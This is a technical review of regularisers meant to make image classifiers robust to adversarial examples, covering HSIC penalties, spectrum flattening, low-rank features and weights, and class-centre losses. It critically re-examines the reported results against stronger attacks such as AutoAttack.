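$$\mathcal{L} + \sum_j \big[\,a\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z_j) - b\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Y, Z_j)\,\big]$$

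Here $X$ is the image, $Y$ is the label, and $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the two terms. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other. For a batch, it takes the similarity of every pair of images, once from the pixels and once from the features, and measures how well the two sets agree. With the simplest measure of similarity, the inner product, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between every pixel and every feature, whereas DeCov sums the squared covariances between pairs of features. With other measures, such as a Gaussian function of distance, HSIC also detects nonlinear dependence.

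The HSIC penalty doesn't compare units with one another, so it doesn't directly penalize duplicate features. It may even reduce the number of directions in use, since representing ten class labels takes at most nine directions.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for a network with Gaussian inputs and a single output, $\mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z)$ limits the average change in the output under a small perturbation. Natural images aren't Gaussian, and the average change can be small even if an attacker can change the network's prediction for many individual images. The theorem is therefore a reason to try the penalty, but it doesn't guarantee that an image classifier trained with it will be robust.

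Without adversarial training, adding the penalty to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 from 8.57% to 34.85%. Clean accuracy was nearly the same with the penalty (95.35%) as without it (95.32%). On MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.3, the penalty raised accuracy under 40-step PGD from 0% to only 8.33%, which is below the 10% expected from random guessing.

Removing either term shows that the two parts of the penalty work together. Without the label term, the CIFAR-10 network's predictions didn't depend on its input and were no better than chance. Without the input term, the network kept its clean accuracy, but its accuracy under PGD-20 was only 1.90%. In the last hidden layer, $\mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z)$ was 6.07 for the network with the full penalty and 3.45 for the ordinary one. By this measure, the more robust network depended more on the image, which doesn't fit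 the simple explanation that discarding information about the image gives robustness. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain in robustness to the balance between the input term and the label term, which rose from 4.76 to 8.30.

The 34.85% is an upper bound on robust accuracy from one PGD attack, and that attack isn't very strong, since it leaves an ordinary network with 8.57% accuracy. Wang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at several perturbation limits on networks trained without adversarial examples. Their penalty did better overall than earlier information-bottleneck methods, although Wang and colleagues call the gain from training on clean images alone modest.

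They tested the HSIC penalty combined with adversarial training more thoroughly, averaging five runs of each method. MART, one of the three methods in the table, is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to images the network already misclassifies. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy without and then with the penalty. The AutoAttack limit is 8/255.

| Data set and network | Adversarial training | Clean | AutoAttack |
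|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 84.71 → 85.73 | 43.42 → 44.46 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 84.07 → 84.10 | 49.38 → 49.43 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | MART | 82.15 → 82.44 | 47.97 → 48.21 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | 86.63 → 87.91 | 47.25 → 47.60 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 85.66 → 85.61 | 52.71 → 53.53 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | MART | 85.94 → 85.52 | 45.48 → 46.99 |
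| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | 59.91 → 63.84 | 20.91 → 21.61 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 60.29 → 60.55 | 26.91 → 27.46 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | MART | 58.42 → 58.93 | 25.09 → 25.21 |

Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in all nine comparisons, by between 0.05 and 1.51 points, and clean accuracy rose in seven. The standard deviations were between 0.05 and 0.2 points, so the smallest gains could be chance. For the ResNet-18 with PGD training, another attack with a different loss lowered accuracy to 41.17% without the penalty and 41.80% with it, so even the AutoAttack figures for that pair are somewhat too high. The choice of adversarial training method mattered more than the penalty. On the ResNet-18, TRADES alone was almost 6 points more accurate under AutoAttack than PGD training alone, whereas adding the HSIC penalty to PGD training raised accuracy by 1 point.

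## Is a flatter or a lower-rank spectrum of features more robust?

Researchers have reported more robust networks both after flattening the eigenspectrum and after lowering its rank. Both approaches are based on the idea that an attacker gains most from directions in which the features normally vary little. Flattening gives these directions more variance, while lowering the rank removes them. The results differ partly because some experiments change activations and others change weights. They also depend on adversarial training and the strength of the attack, and the strongest result for low rank was measured with an attack that missed many adversarial examples.

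### The case for a flatter spectrum

A shift that is small compared with the normal variation along a strong principal component can be as large as the normal variation along a weak one. In *Adversarial training with distribution normalization and margin balance*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) argue that features with small variance make a network vulnerable. Their method constrains the covariance matrix to be the identity, so that all directions have equal variance. The same group had earlier measured how much an attack adds along each eigenvector and found that directions with small eigenvalues were less robust. Their earlier method, feature spectral regularisation, therefore adds a penalty that flattens the spectrum.

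Equal variances alone can't protect a network, because a layer that merely amplifies a weak component also amplifies any perturbation along it. Flattening can help only if the network puts new signal into the weak directions. Adversarial training encourages this, because a network that amplifies a faint detail of the image does badly on training images in which the attacker has altered that detail. This may be why flattening looks more promising with adversarial training than without it, although there may not be enough robust signal to fill hundreds of directions.

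Cheng and colleagues also enlarge the smallest margin between classes. They report better adversarial robustness with both changes together, so this gain doesn't show how much the flat spectrum contributed.

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) offers indirect support for protecting weak directions. Its experiments leave the features unchanged and compare adversarial training that defends all principal components equally, in proportion to the variance each explains, or in inverse proportion to it. The equal and inverse defences appeared to work well. However, the paper describes these experiments as simple, and defending a weak direction is not the same as giving it more variance.

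### A flat covariance that means the opposite

A theoretical result in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) also seems to favour a flat spectrum, but it concerns a model's estimate of how uncertain each feature is, not the covariance of a network's hidden features. The paper analyses a model that learns the covariance of Gaussian data under attack. As the perturbation limit grows, the learned covariance becomes more like the identity matrix, with more variance assigned to features that originally had little. A flat estimate of this kind has almost the reverse effect of whitening.

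A standard classifier for two Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$ shows why. It reads the data along the direction

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

so it divides each signal by the variance of that feature. Take two features with signals 1 and 0.1 and variances 1 and 0.01. The readout weights are 1 and 10, and the mean of each class lies only 0.20 from the boundary. These are the same weights that whitening produced in the earlier example. If the classifier uses the identity matrix as its covariance instead, the weights become 1 and 0.1, and the distance rises to 1.005.

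The larger distance reduces clean accuracy from 92% to 84% in this example because the classifier now makes little use of a weak but informative feature. A robust classifier in this model relies less on weak directions, as if they were noisier than they are, which is closer to removing them than to amplifying them.

### Low-rank activations

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, try to remove the weak directions during training. They want the features $a_i$ of all images to lie close to one subspace of low dimension. Making each batch low-rank wouldn't achieve this, because different batches could occupy different subspaces. They therefore train an additional matrix $W$, shared by all batches, whose rank is at most $r$, and add two terms to the classification loss:

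$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|W^\top(a_i+b)-(a_i+b)\big\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|1-\|a_i\|\big|$$

The first term is small if $W$ can reproduce the features after an offset $b$, which is possible only if they lie near a subspace with at most $r$ dimensions. The second term keeps the length of each feature vector near 1. Without it, the networks lowered the first term merely by shrinking their activations, which also lowers the DeCov loss.

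Training begins with 50 ordinary epochs. After that, gradient descent updates $W$ along with the network, and every ten steps the program replaces $W$ with a rank-$r$ approximation. $W$ is not needed at test time, so the final network has its usual architecture. Sanyal and colleagues apply the method to the penultimate layer with $r = 100$, and in some networks also to the 16,384 activations before the last residual block, with $r = 500$.

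In the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, about ten directions already held most of the variation in the penultimate layer. The regulariser removed nearly all the variation outside them. The activations before the last block became clearly lower-rank only in the networks with a second regulariser there.

All the networks were trained only on clean images. The table gives their accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack. The direct attack uses the gradients of the network under test, while the transferred attack uses perturbations computed on an ordinary network.

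| Network | Clean | Direct, 8/255 | Transferred, 8/255 | Direct, 20/255 | Transferred, 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 95.4 | 31.0 | – | 4.5 | – |
| ResNet-50, one low-rank layer | 95.4 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 20.6 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 94.6 | 26.7 | – | 2.3 | – |
| ResNet-18, one low-rank layer | 94.9 | 31.3 | 60.8 | 15.7 | 23.6 |
| ResNet-18, two low-rank layers | 94.5 | 37.6 | 62.5 | 23.6 | 25.8 |

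For the ResNet-50, the transferred examples worked much better than the direct attack, which is the usual sign of gradient masking. At 20/255, the direct attack missed adversarial examples for at least 56% of the test images, and its success hardly changed when the perturbation limit rose from 8/255 to 20/255. If the ResNet-50's 78.5% measured its true robustness, it would be higher than the 72.03% that Huang and colleagues later reached under AutoAttack with adversarial training and 50 million synthetic images. Sanyal and colleagues included the transferred attack because they suspected that low-rank features might mask gradients, but they still present the direct results as evidence of robustness.

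The table doesn't show this problem for ResNet-18, because the direct attack was stronger than the transferred one. The gains at 8/255 were also much smaller, at 5 points with one low-rank layer and 11 with two. On CIFAR-100 with all hundred classes, the regulariser raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under the direct attack only from 21.8% to 23.6%.

Another experiment does suggest masking in the ResNet-18. It measured how long a perturbation has to be, relative to the image, to fool the network on more than 99% of test images. With DeepFool, the average was 0.016 for the ordinary network and 0.17 for the network with a low-rank layer, an apparent tenfold improvement. But perturbations computed on the ordinary network fooled the low-rank network at a relative length of 0.047. DeepFool is supposed to find the smallest perturbation, yet those it found for the low-rank network were more than three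 times as long as necessary. The remaining improvement is threefold at most, and a better attack could reduce it further.

The attack was also weak on ordinary networks. An undefended ResNet-18 with 94.6% clean accuracy classified 26.7% of attacked images correctly, whereas other researchers' 20-step PGD reduced a nearly identical network's accuracy to 0.00% at the same limit. Sanyal and colleagues identified one possible cause. An attack that runs for a fixed number of steps may fool the network and then continue until the image is classified correctly again, which makes it weaker than an attack that stops at the first success.

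### Random noise and the loss of information

Gradient masking can't explain a network's tolerance of random noise, because generating the noise doesn't require a gradient. Sanyal and colleagues added Gaussian noise to each CIFAR-10 pixel with a probability of 0.4. The regulariser raised accuracy from 57.7% to 75.1% for the ResNet-18 and from 69.7% to 75.1% for the ResNet-50. When every pixel received noise, all the networks performed close to chance, with accuracies between 7% and 13%.

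This is better evidence that the regulariser suppresses irrelevant variation, but it isn't evidence of adversarial robustness. For a linear classifier, only the part of a perturbation along the readout direction changes the score. A random perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image is spread over 3,072 dimensions, so on average only about 1/55 of its length lies along that direction, whereas an attacker can align the whole perturbation with it. A network may therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still fail under a much smaller attack.

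The low-rank features also contain less information about distinctions that the training labels ignore, so they suit a fixed task better than one that may change. Sanyal and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100 and then fitted linear classifiers to their features. On the broad categories, the regulariser raised accuracy from 75.6% to 78.1%, and from 48% to 72% when the classifier used only five principal components. But on the 100 detailed classes, which the networks were not trained to distinguish, accuracy fell from 52% to 48%.

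Low rank alone did not produce these benefits. Sanyal and colleagues also built a network with a linear layer that could output only low-rank features. The perturbation needed to change half its predictions was about as small as for an ordinary network, while the regularised networks required one about twice as large. They suggest that the narrow layer blocks useful gradients early in training, before it has learned which directions matter.

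### Low-rank weights

Lowering the rank of the weights is a different intervention. Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, measure this rank as

$$\bar r(W) = \frac{\|W\|_*}{\|W\|_F}$$

where the nuclear norm $\|W\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values and $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. They call this the effective rank, but it differs from the entropy-based measure of the same name. A matrix with 16 equal singular values and no others has $\bar r = 4$, so its square is the better guide to the number of directions.

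Langenberg and colleagues prove that a linear classifier can become more robust by ignoring directions in which the data are always zero. Suppose each image has two pixels, the second pixel is always 0, and the classifier adds them. An attacker who can change each pixel by $\epsilon$ can change the score by $2\epsilon$. If the classifier ignores the second pixel, it gives the same answer on every clean image, but the attacker can change the score by only $\epsilon$. In general, the classifier projects its weights onto the subspace that contains the data. When the attack is limited by how much each pixel can change, the theorem also requires that the projection doesn't spread the weights over more pixels, because that could increase the attacker's total effect.

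This agrees with Nar and colleagues' margin argument about directions that contain no information. But real images usually vary at least slightly in every direction, and some of that variation may help to identify the class. The theorem doesn't cover the tradeoff between the accuracy such a direction adds and the vulnerability it creates.

The experiments used two small networks. One had five hidden layers of 20 units and classified MNIST digits. The other had two convolutional layers, followed by a layer of 128 units, and classified clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.05 lowered both the effective rank and the number of large weights, most visibly in the first layer of the MNIST network. The effect was weaker in the convolutional network.

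They then tried to reproduce this pattern without adversarial examples, by penalising the nuclear norm and the sum of the absolute weights. The networks became substantially harder to fool with FGSM, PGD and a third gradient-based attack. In the convolutional network, robustness improved as the nuclear-norm penalty increased, but clean accuracy fell:

| Training on Fashion-MNIST | Clean accuracy (%) |
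|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.41 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 86.40 |
| Penalty on absolute weights only | 89.17 |
| The same, plus nuclear-norm penalty of 0.05 | 86.23 |
| The same, plus nuclear-norm penalty of 0.1 | 86.14 |
| The same, plus nuclear-norm penalty of 0.5 | 83.99 |

The penalties did not make networks as robust as adversarial training did, and the network with the strongest penalty was less accurate than the adversarially trained one on both clean and attacked images. But a lower rank doesn't always reduce clean accuracy. On MNIST, a nuclear-norm penalty on the first layer alone raised clean accuracy from 95.08% to 96.81%.

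The results don't isolate the effect of rank. A nuclear-norm penalty shrinks all singular values, including the largest, so it also limits how much the layer can stretch a perturbation. In the MNIST network, the penalty on absolute weights lowered the effective rank without any nuclear-norm penalty, so the effects of sparsity and rank are hard to separate. The attack success rate was the share of correctly classified images that changed class, which can fall even if the network classifies fewer images correctly overall. Langenberg and colleagues didn't test transferred examples, which might have exposed masked gradients.

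Some results in the low-rank activation study suggest that limiting the weights' largest singular value may matter more than lowering their rank. At 8/255, an ordinary ResNet-50 had 31.0% accuracy under PGD-20. Stable rank normalisation, which lowers both the largest singular value and a soft measure of rank, raised this to 37.6%. Spectral normalisation, which limits only the largest singular value, raised it to 43.8%. At 20/255 the two methods were nearly equal, with 18.4% and 18.1%. These figures come from the same weak attack, so the ranking may not hold under a stronger one.

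### Why low-rank weights don't imply low-rank features

The ReLU can add directions along which features vary. For example, if one unit's values on three images are 1, −1 and 2 before the ReLU and another's are −1, 1 and −2, the two units vary along one direction. After the ReLU, their values are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0), which vary along two. This example is a slight variation on a counterexample by Sanyal and colleagues. In a trained network, they also reduced the matrix of activations before the ReLU to rank 100 and found that it had full rank afterwards, although the first 100 directions still held 94% of the variance.

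Features can also be concentrated in a few directions when the rank of the weights is not constrained. The ordinary ResNets had penultimate features concentrated in about ten directions, presumably because separating ten classes takes few directions. Findings about the rank of weights are therefore only weak evidence about feature diversity.

### RankMax and RankMin

The most direct comparison raised and lowered the rank of the weights in otherwise similar networks. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues set out to check the claims of Langenberg and colleagues on larger networks. They first trained each network normally or adversarially and then changed the rank of its layers periodically during 15 further epochs, or 8 for the fully connected network:

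- RankMin sets all singular values below a threshold to zero.
- RankMax reduces all singular values above a chosen constant to that constant, which makes the remaining ones more equal.

For a layer with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, clipping at 1 leaves four equal values and raises $\bar r$ from 1.71 to 2. Removing the two smallest values instead lowers $\bar r$ to 1.34. Training continues after each change, so the network can adapt to it. Measurements across the layers of the ResNet-18 confirmed that clipping raised $\bar r$ and removal lowered it.

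The table gives accuracy in per cent under PGD-20. The limit for ordinary training is 1/255 because at 8/255 all the ordinarily trained ResNets had almost 0% accuracy, whatever their rank.

| Data set and network | Training | Limit | Unchanged rank | RankMin | RankMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ordinary | 1/255 | 31.98 | 31.53 | 22.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 without skip connections | ordinary | 1/255 | 31.34 | 30.37 | 18.81 |
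| CIFAR-10, fully connected network | ordinary | 1/255 | 28.94 | 28.48 | 26.63 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ordinary | 1/255 | 17.50 | 17.63 | 16.95 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 without skip connections | ordinary | 1/255 | 13.70 | 13.53 | 11.74 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | adversarial | 8/255 | 35.38 | 33.68 | 35.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 without skip connections | adversarial | 8/255 | 35.95 | 33.97 | 36.45 |
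| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | adversarial | 8/255 | 17.81 | 16.64 | 16.80 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 without skip connections | adversarial | 8/255 | 17.62 | 16.77 | 17.72 |

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that robustness does not imply low-rank weights, or vice versa, and that rank plays little or no role in how well convolutional networks classify images. The first conclusion fits the table well. After adversarial training, RankMin reduced robust accuracy in all four comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.0 points, and clean accuracy by about 1 point. After ordinary training, RankMin changed robust accuracy by less than 1 point.

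The broader claim that rank hardly matters fits the ordinarily trained networks less well. RankMax made all five less robust, and the two CIFAR-10 ResNets lost 10 and 12.5 points. Their clean accuracy fell by only about 1 point, so general damage to the networks probably doesn't explain the loss.

RankMax didn't help, although clipping the largest singular values should limit how far a layer stretches perturbations. Batch normalisation may explain this, because it rescales each feature to a standard variance. If clipping shrinks the strong directions and batch normalisation then enlarges everything again, the weak directions end up amplified. Whitening can harm a network in the same way, and it also made the fully connected network of Nassar and colleagues less robust. Goldblum and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

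With adversarial training, raising the rank with RankMax had little effect, changing robust accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.5 points. The table has no repeated runs, so changes this small could be chance. This result fits the idea that adversarial training stops a network from relying on amplified but fragile details, but it does not support the stronger idea that additional directions make an adversarially trained network more robust.

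The adversarially trained networks were also far from the best of their kind. The ResNet-18 in the table had 35.38% accuracy under PGD-20, while the one that Gonçalves and colleagues trained had 49.12%. Robust overfitting is a likely cause, because the CIFAR-100 networks reached more than 99.7% accuracy on their training images but only about 50% on clean test images. Rank might have a different effect in networks without this problem, or in networks that train under a rank constraint from the beginning instead of for the last 15 epochs. Goldblum and colleagues also changed only the rank, while Langenberg and colleagues claimed that low rank and sparsity help together.

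### Choosing directions by their robustness

Flattening treats all directions alike, and ordinary rank reduction keeps those with the most variance. Neither directly accounts for how easily an attacker can move the features along a given direction. A high-variance direction may be fragile if earlier layers amplify small image changes along it, and a low-variance one may be hard to attack.

*Robust Feature Inference* (2023) proposes to select directions by a robustness score instead of by their eigenvalues. The method starts from a network that has finished training, ordinarily or adversarially, and computes the eigenvectors of its feature covariance matrix. It keeps the $K$ eigenvectors with the highest scores and projects the model onto the subspace they span. If these eigenvectors are the columns of a matrix $U$, and $\beta$ contains the classification head's weights for one class, the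 projection amounts to replacing $\beta$ with

$$\beta' = UU^\top\beta$$

This replacement happens once, so classifying an image takes no longer than before, whereas many other test-time defences need extra computation for every image. The projection adds no random or discontinuous component that would mask gradients, so an attacker can run PGD on the modified network as usual. The hidden layer keeps all its directions, but some of them no longer affect the head's output.

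The paper derives the most robust subspace for a generalised additive model, which adds up separate functions of the inputs. A deep network isn't such a model, so the result motivates the selection rule but doesn't prove that it works for image classifiers. The experiments cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet.

Sanyal and colleagues report that projecting a fully trained network's activations onto a low-rank subspace gave neither the compression nor the robustness of their regulariser. A projection that keeps the highest-variance directions can retain fragile ones and discard robust ones, so this result doesn't rule out robust feature inference. The result also suggests that adversarial training is the better starting point, since a projection can only select from directions the network has already learned.

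## Does pushing the features of different classes apart help?

Pushing the features of different classes apart has added little robustness against strong attacks. Two well-known networks trained this way had reported robust accuracies of just over 30% on CIFAR-10, but later attacks reduced both to less than 1%. Adding separation to adversarial training raises accuracy under PGD by several points, but most of the gain disappears under other attacks.

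### Separating classes does not diversify units

These methods act on the distances between images in feature space, not on the covariances between units. The difference is easiest to see if one splits the feature covariance matrix into two parts:

$$C = C_{\text{within}} + C_{\text{between}}$$

$C_{\text{within}}$ is the covariance of the features within a class, averaged over classes, and $C_{\text{between}}$ is the covariance of the class means. A decorrelation penalty acts on their sum, while a separation penalty enlarges $C_{\text{between}}$ and usually shrinks $C_{\text{within}}$.

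If training pulled ten equally common classes onto ten equally spaced points, the nine directions these points span would have equal variance. The participation ratio would then be 9, whether the layer had 64 units or 1,024. Full separation therefore both flattens the nonzero part of the spectrum and lowers the rank of the features.

Real networks don't reach this extreme, but separating the classes pushes them towards it. The variation within a class includes details that the labels ignore, and features that lose those details are less useful for finer distinctions, as the low-rank features of Sanyal and colleagues were. Placing every pair of classes equally far apart also discourages features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks.

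To make a network classify a cat as a dog, an attacker has to move the cat's features into the region for dogs. A wider gap between the classes should make this harder, unless earlier layers stretch perturbations by just as much.

### Learned class centres at several layers

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, give each class a centre in feature space and learn the centres together with the network. For image $i$ with features $f_i$ and class $y_i$, and $k$ classes with centres $w_j$, they add this term to the cross-entropy loss:

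$$\|f_i - w_{y_i}\| - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq y_i}\Big(\|f_i - w_j\| + \|w_{y_i} - w_j\|\Big)$$

The first distance pulls the features towards the centre of their own class. The second pushes them away from the other centres, and the third pushes the centres away from one another.

For CIFAR-10, Mustafa and colleagues divided a ResNet-110 into five stages and applied the term to the last three, which are the final two groups of convolutional layers and the 1,024-unit fully connected layer after them. At the first of these three stages, a small side branch first maps the features to 512 numbers. They trained the network for 200 epochs with cross-entropy alone, then for 300 more with the new term.

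They attacked the network with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value, slightly less than 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.80 | 21.4 | 0.01 |
| Class centres | 90.45 | 67.7 | 27.2 |
| Class centres and PGD adversarial training | 91.89 | 74.9 | 46.7 |

Using the term at several layers worked better than using it at one. Accuracy under PGD was 13.56% with the term at the last stage alone, 20.70% at the last two stages, and 27.23% at the last three. Using it at the first stage alone lowered clean accuracy to 74.30% and left PGD accuracy at 0.01%, presumably because the early features are too simple to separate the classes.

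*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack and tested the ResNet-110 that Mustafa and colleagues released. It had 89.16% clean accuracy and 0.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. Croce and Hein give its previously reported robust accuracy as 32.32%. These figures match neither the version with adversarial training nor the one without it, so it is unclear which version they tested. They may therefore not have checked the 46.7% for the adversarially trained version. That version's clean accuracy is suspicious, though, because adversarial training appears to have raised it.

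Most of the gap probably comes from an attack that stopped too early. Mustafa and colleagues' PGD took ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation limit, so it could move a pixel value to the limit only if every step went in the same direction. One of the PGD variants in AutoAttack also maximises the cross-entropy loss, but it takes 100 steps, which start at twice the limit and shrink when progress stalls. That variant alone reduced accuracy to 8.16%. A second variant with a different loss reduced it to 1.13%, and FAB reduced it to 0.71%. Even Square, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 33.91%, close to the accuracy reported for the original defence.

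Mustafa and colleagues had checked for gradient masking. Their multi-step attacks worked better than FGSM, direct attacks worked better than examples transferred from another network, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation limit grew. They also attacked the combined loss, including the distances to the centres, which lowered accuracy only from 27.2% to 27.09%. The network passed all these checks and still had almost no robustness, so although such checks can expose a bad evaluation, passing them doesn't show that the attack was strong enough.

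Mustafa and colleagues argue that if an attacker can move the features by at most $\lambda$, a gap of more than $2\lambda$ between the closest features of different classes guarantees robustness. However, their loss widens the gap without keeping $\lambda$ small. Suppose two class centres are 1 apart, and an image's features lie between them, 0.2 from their own centre and 0.8 from the other. The added term is then $0.2 - (0.8 + 1) = -1.6$. Multiplying all features and centres by ten lowers the term to −16, but it also makes $\lambda$ ten times larger, so the network is no more robust.

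### Fixed class centres

The Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss avoids this problem of scale by fixing the centres before training. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, place all the centres at the same distance from the origin and make the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. For three classes, the centres form an equilateral triangle, and for four, a regular tetrahedron. Training then replaces cross-entropy with

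$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MMC}} = \frac{1}{2}\|z - \mu_y\|^2$$

where $z$ are the penultimate features and $\mu_y$ is the fixed centre for the correct class. At test time, the network chooses the class with the nearest centre.

Pang and colleagues build on earlier work suggesting that robust training needs more data than ordinary training. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between class scores, so a network can keep lowering it by moving features further out, which spreads them thinly. The MMC loss instead packs the features of each class around one point, which Pang and colleagues argue gives each image enough neighbours for robust learning. But the dense regions contain the features of clean training images. The loss adds no new images, and it doesn't force the features of a slightly altered image to stay in the dense region.

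The experiments use ten classes with centres at a distance of 10 from the origin, so any two centres are 14.9 apart. A feature vector at its own centre therefore has to move 7.45 to reach the boundary. A perturbation within the 8/255 limit can be up to 1.74 long, and the MMC loss doesn't prevent a network from stretching one of that length by a factor of 4.3, which is enough to move the features to the boundary.

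Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with perturbations of up to 8/255. The table shows percentage accuracy under untargeted PGD attacks. The attacks on the MMC networks use distances to the centres instead of cross-entropy.

| Training | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| MMC with randomly placed centres | 92.3 | 29.2 | 18.4 |
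| MMC | 92.7 | 36.0 | 24.8 |

The random centres were meant to show whether the gain came from the compactness of the classes or from the distance between their centres. Most of the gain remained when the centres were no longer as far apart as possible, so Pang and colleagues credit compactness and regard the best arrangement of centres as a further improvement. But the attack overestimated robustness, so the comparison may show only which network was harder for this attack to fool.

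Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, reduced the accuracy of an MMC network on CIFAR-10 to under 0.5% at a limit of 0.031. They first looked at the class scores, which the network computes from the distances to the centres. The highest score was usually near 0 and the others near −200, which fits the geometry because the squared distance between two centres is 222. A score difference of 200 gives a wrong class a probability of about $10^{-87}$, too small for the single-precision numbers that networks normally use. The computed probability of the correct class is then exactly 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy is exactly 0, so an attack that follows this gradient makes no progress.

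Dividing the scores by a large constant makes the probabilities less extreme. When Tramèr and colleagues did this, accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%. They then dropped cross-entropy and minimised the squared distance between the features and the centre of a wrong class. They repeated the attack for every wrong class and counted it as successful if any attempt worked.

Tramèr and colleagues write that the original evaluation had no adaptive attacks, but a version of the paper by Pang and colleagues includes some. One of them minimises the same distance to a wrong class's centre, and accuracy under it was 26.6% after 50 steps. The number of target classes probably explains much of the difference, since an image that survives an attack towards one wrong class may still be misclassified under an attack towards one of the other eight.

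The attacks in the table above have a different weakness, which is that one of their objectives pushes the features away from the correct centre but not towards any other. Moving the features perpendicular to all the centres adds the same amount to every squared distance, so the nearest centre stays the same however far they move. This objective can therefore be high without the attack being close to success.

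Croce and Hein's results for separate attacks show the same failure. The second PGD column in the table uses a loss that divides one difference between class scores by another, so multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't change the loss. The last row gives results for a WideResNet-34-10 with standard adversarial training and no separation term.

| Network | Clean | Reported robust accuracy | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, scale-free loss | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
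|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned centres, ResNet-110 | 89.16 | 32.32 | 8.16 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 33.91 | 0.28 |
| MMC, ResNet-110 | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| MMC and adversarial training, ResNet-32 | 80.89 | 55.0 | 57.07 | 43.50 | 44.06 | 49.73 | 43.48 |
| Adversarial training only | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |

When the MMC network was trained without adversarial training, PGD on cross-entropy fooled it on hardly any images, while the scale-free version fooled it on all of them. The size of the scores caused this gradient masking. The network with learned centres failed differently, because even PGD on cross-entropy defeated it once the attack ran for longer.

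### A fixed ratio of distances, layer by layer

A more recent method controls how far apart the classes are instead of maximising the distance. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary end-to-end training produces fragile features because nothing controls the geometry of each hidden layer. They train the layers one at a time, freezing each before moving on to the next. The loss for a layer is

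$$\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B} - \alpha\right| + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$$

where $d_F$ measures the squared distances between images of different classes, $d_B$ measures those between images of the same class, and $\alpha$ is the target ratio. The second term is the cross-entropy of a temporary classification head with random, frozen weights. After the last hidden layer, a final head learns to classify from its features.

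Because $d_F/d_B$ is a ratio, a network can't satisfy the first term just by enlarging its features. The target is also modest. In an experiment with the digits 0 and 1, Ren and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.1, with both distances averaged over pairs. If the variance within each class is $\sigma^2$ and the class means are $D$ apart, the average squared distance is $2\sigma^2$ within a class and $2\sigma^2 + D^2$ between classes. A ratio of 1.1 then gives $D^2 = 0.2\sigma^2$, so only about 5% of the total variance lies between the classes. This is far from collapsing each class to a point, although Ren and colleagues describe the classes as compact.

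Their main experiments used a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,000 tanh units, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 images converted to greyscale and reduced to 28×28 pixels. They tested it with FGSM and random Gaussian noise, and averaged the results over ten runs. Its clean accuracy was similar to that of a network trained end to end in the ordinary way, and its accuracy fell more slowly under both tests. Classifiers on deeper layers were more robust than those on earlier ones.

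Ren and colleagues also found that the features became less diverse with depth, with the effective rank falling from layer to layer. The later part of the eigenspectrum decayed faster than in the ordinary network, which they link to a smoother response to small changes in the image. This agrees with the theory that a smooth code needs a spectrum that decays quickly. But their method also changes how the layers learn, so the spectrum may not be the cause of the robustness.

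These tests are too weak to show that the method succeeds where the earlier ones failed. The network with learned centres also looked robust under FGSM, with 67.7% accuracy. The tanh units can mask gradients, as can the sigmoid units in Nassar and colleagues' experiments. A multi-step attack on colour images, using several losses, would be much more informative.

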